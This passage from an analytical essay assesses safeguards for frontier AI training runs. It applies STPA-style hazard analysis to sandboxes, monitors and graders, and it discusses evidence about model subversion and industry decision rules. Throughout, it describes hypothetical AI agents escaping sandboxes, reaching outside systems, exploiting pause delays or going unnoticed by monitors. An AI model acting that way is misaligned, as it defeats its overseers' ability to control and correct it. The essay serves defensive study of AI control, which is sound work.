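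The figures are invented, but the two monitoring claims could plausibly differ in this way, because an attempt that looks like ordinary work may be more likely to get past both the sandbox and the monitor. With the same agent, sandbox and monitor, the developer would meet its target under the layer-by-layer argument and miss it under the whole-stack argument.

To look for common causes, the developer would ask what the three safeguards share, which may be their reliance on AI models. The guidelines suggest using AI agents to clean the training data, OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack its sandboxes, and its monitoring relies on models to review and investigate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If these models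 share a blind spot, it could open a hole in all three layers at once.

People can also be a common cause of failure. The guidelines require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If all three read the same report, a mistake in it could mislead all of them. The blogger thezvi would also require approval from board members and technical staff, so that the approvals do not all come from one level of management.

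The blogger also wants OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. These records would help a developer who makes the whole-stack argument, because attempts that the sandbox stopped show how often alignment training failed, and the developer can replay them to see whether the monitor would have detected them. Most of this evidence is missing if a company records only successful escapes.

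The evidence for one claim can also depend on another claim being true. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which thezvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not provoke subversion.
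3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The four claims support the same conclusion, but the evidence for the third depends on the fourth, and the evidence for the second may too. If the fourth claim is false, a model might have attempted subversion without anybody noticing, so months of clean records would be much weaker evidence for the third. The evidence for the second would also be weaker if the testers rely on a model's reasoning to recognise subversion. Apollo would therefore do well to examine the fourth claim early.

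### An STPA-style analysis of the run

The whole-stack argument has to cover interactions as well as common causes. To look for interactions, the developer could use STPA, Leveson's method of asking how each control action might lead to a hazard. The hazard here is that the agent can affect outside systems while nobody can stop it. One important control action is pausing the run.

| How the action is unsafe | Pausing the training run |
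|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The person on call mistakes a real alert for a false alarm |
| Somebody takes it when it is dangerous | The pause also stops the monitor, while a program that the agent started elsewhere keeps running |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pause comes after the agent has reached an outside system |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The team restarts the run before it has closed the gap in the sandbox |

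The analyst then asks why each of these might happen. The person on call might dismiss a real alert about outside contact as a fault in the monitor because she believes the sandbox has no connection to the internet. The better the sandbox's record, the more reason she has to think so. Her trust in containment weakens monitoring, as the solvent operator's trust in her alarm did. The developer could reduce this problem by giving her an independent reading of network traffic, so she does not have to choose between trusting the monitor and trusting the sandbox.

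According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Response teams should then pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore have an hour to act even if everyone meets the targets. In the Hugging Face attack, more than 30 hours passed between the escape and the breach, so a response within an hour would have been quick enough. The analyst would also have to ask what a faster agent could do in that hour.

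Scoring the model's work is also a control action. An analyst who asked when a low score could be dangerous might find the problem with graders that can read the model's reasoning. She would then ask whether the people who adjust the graders tell the people who run the monitor. If they don't, the monitoring team will keep quoting a miss rate measured before the change. The Milstar launch had a similar problem, because each group misunderstood what the others had tested. A simple remedy would be a rule that anyone who changes a grader must have the monitor's miss rate measured again.

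The developer would not have learned from this analysis that the monitor misses half of the escapes. The developer needs the measurements for that, and needs the analysis to identify which measurements are out of date after a change in training.

### Assurance after the fact

Leveson's more basic objection applies even to a good argument about the whole stack. She thinks engineers spend too much effort on assuring a system's safety after they have designed it. By then, a serious change is expensive and may introduce new problems, so everyone involved has a reason not to find a flaw that would require one. Assurance can become a formality that leads people to accept an unsafe design.

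Leveson's example is the crash of a British Royal Air Force Nimrod at Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2006. The accident report concluded that the people responsible for assurance had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for features that might make it unsafe. Leveson wants engineers to identify safety requirements before a detailed design exists, and to assure each decision as they make it.

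An AI developer is under the same pressure, because a company that has paid for a large training run will want its safety case to succeed. The developer can also follow much of Leveson's advice, because engineers design the sandbox, the graders and the monitor before training starts. It is much cheaper to decide in advance that graders will never see the reasoning than to discover afterwards that they did.

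Her advice is harder to apply to the model itself, because its developers do not specify its behaviour as engineers specify a valve's. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Some assurance of such models has to come after training, because that is when people find out what they do.

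The main reply to Leveson is that a developer still has to decide whether to start a training run, and a regulator whether to permit a product. Both need a rule for telling when the safeguards are good enough, and Leveson's definition of risk, as the power of controls to enforce constraints, does not provide one.

The rules developers have published so far are vague. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with high capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Two people could look at the same two filters and disagree about whether 6% is sufficient. Still, the company has sometimes acted on its standards even when this delayed its own training. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its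 research environments and expand monitoring, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI later proposed an industry-wide rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on monitorability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

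Monitorability is a reasonable place to start because so much other evidence depends on it. But a rule based on it could create a new interaction. If a developer kept adjusting a model's training until it passed a particular monitorability test, the model might pass without being easier to monitor in real use. The assessor would need tests that the developer had not used in training.

A decision rule also does not have to encourage the attitude that Leveson criticises. The September guidelines include dissents and pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain how. That gives somebody the job of arguing that the system is unsafe. The outside assessments may also help. Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

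A regulator could require that no more than 2% of harmful requests get past both of the chatbot's filters. The company's layer-by-layer estimate of 1% would have met that limit, but the measured rate of 6% would not. If the company then improved the filters and none of 1,000 new harmful requests got through, the regulator could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3% for requests like those in the test. If the company later retrained the chatbot so that it worded its answers differently, the answer filter would be checking different material, so the company would have to repeat the test with both filters in place.
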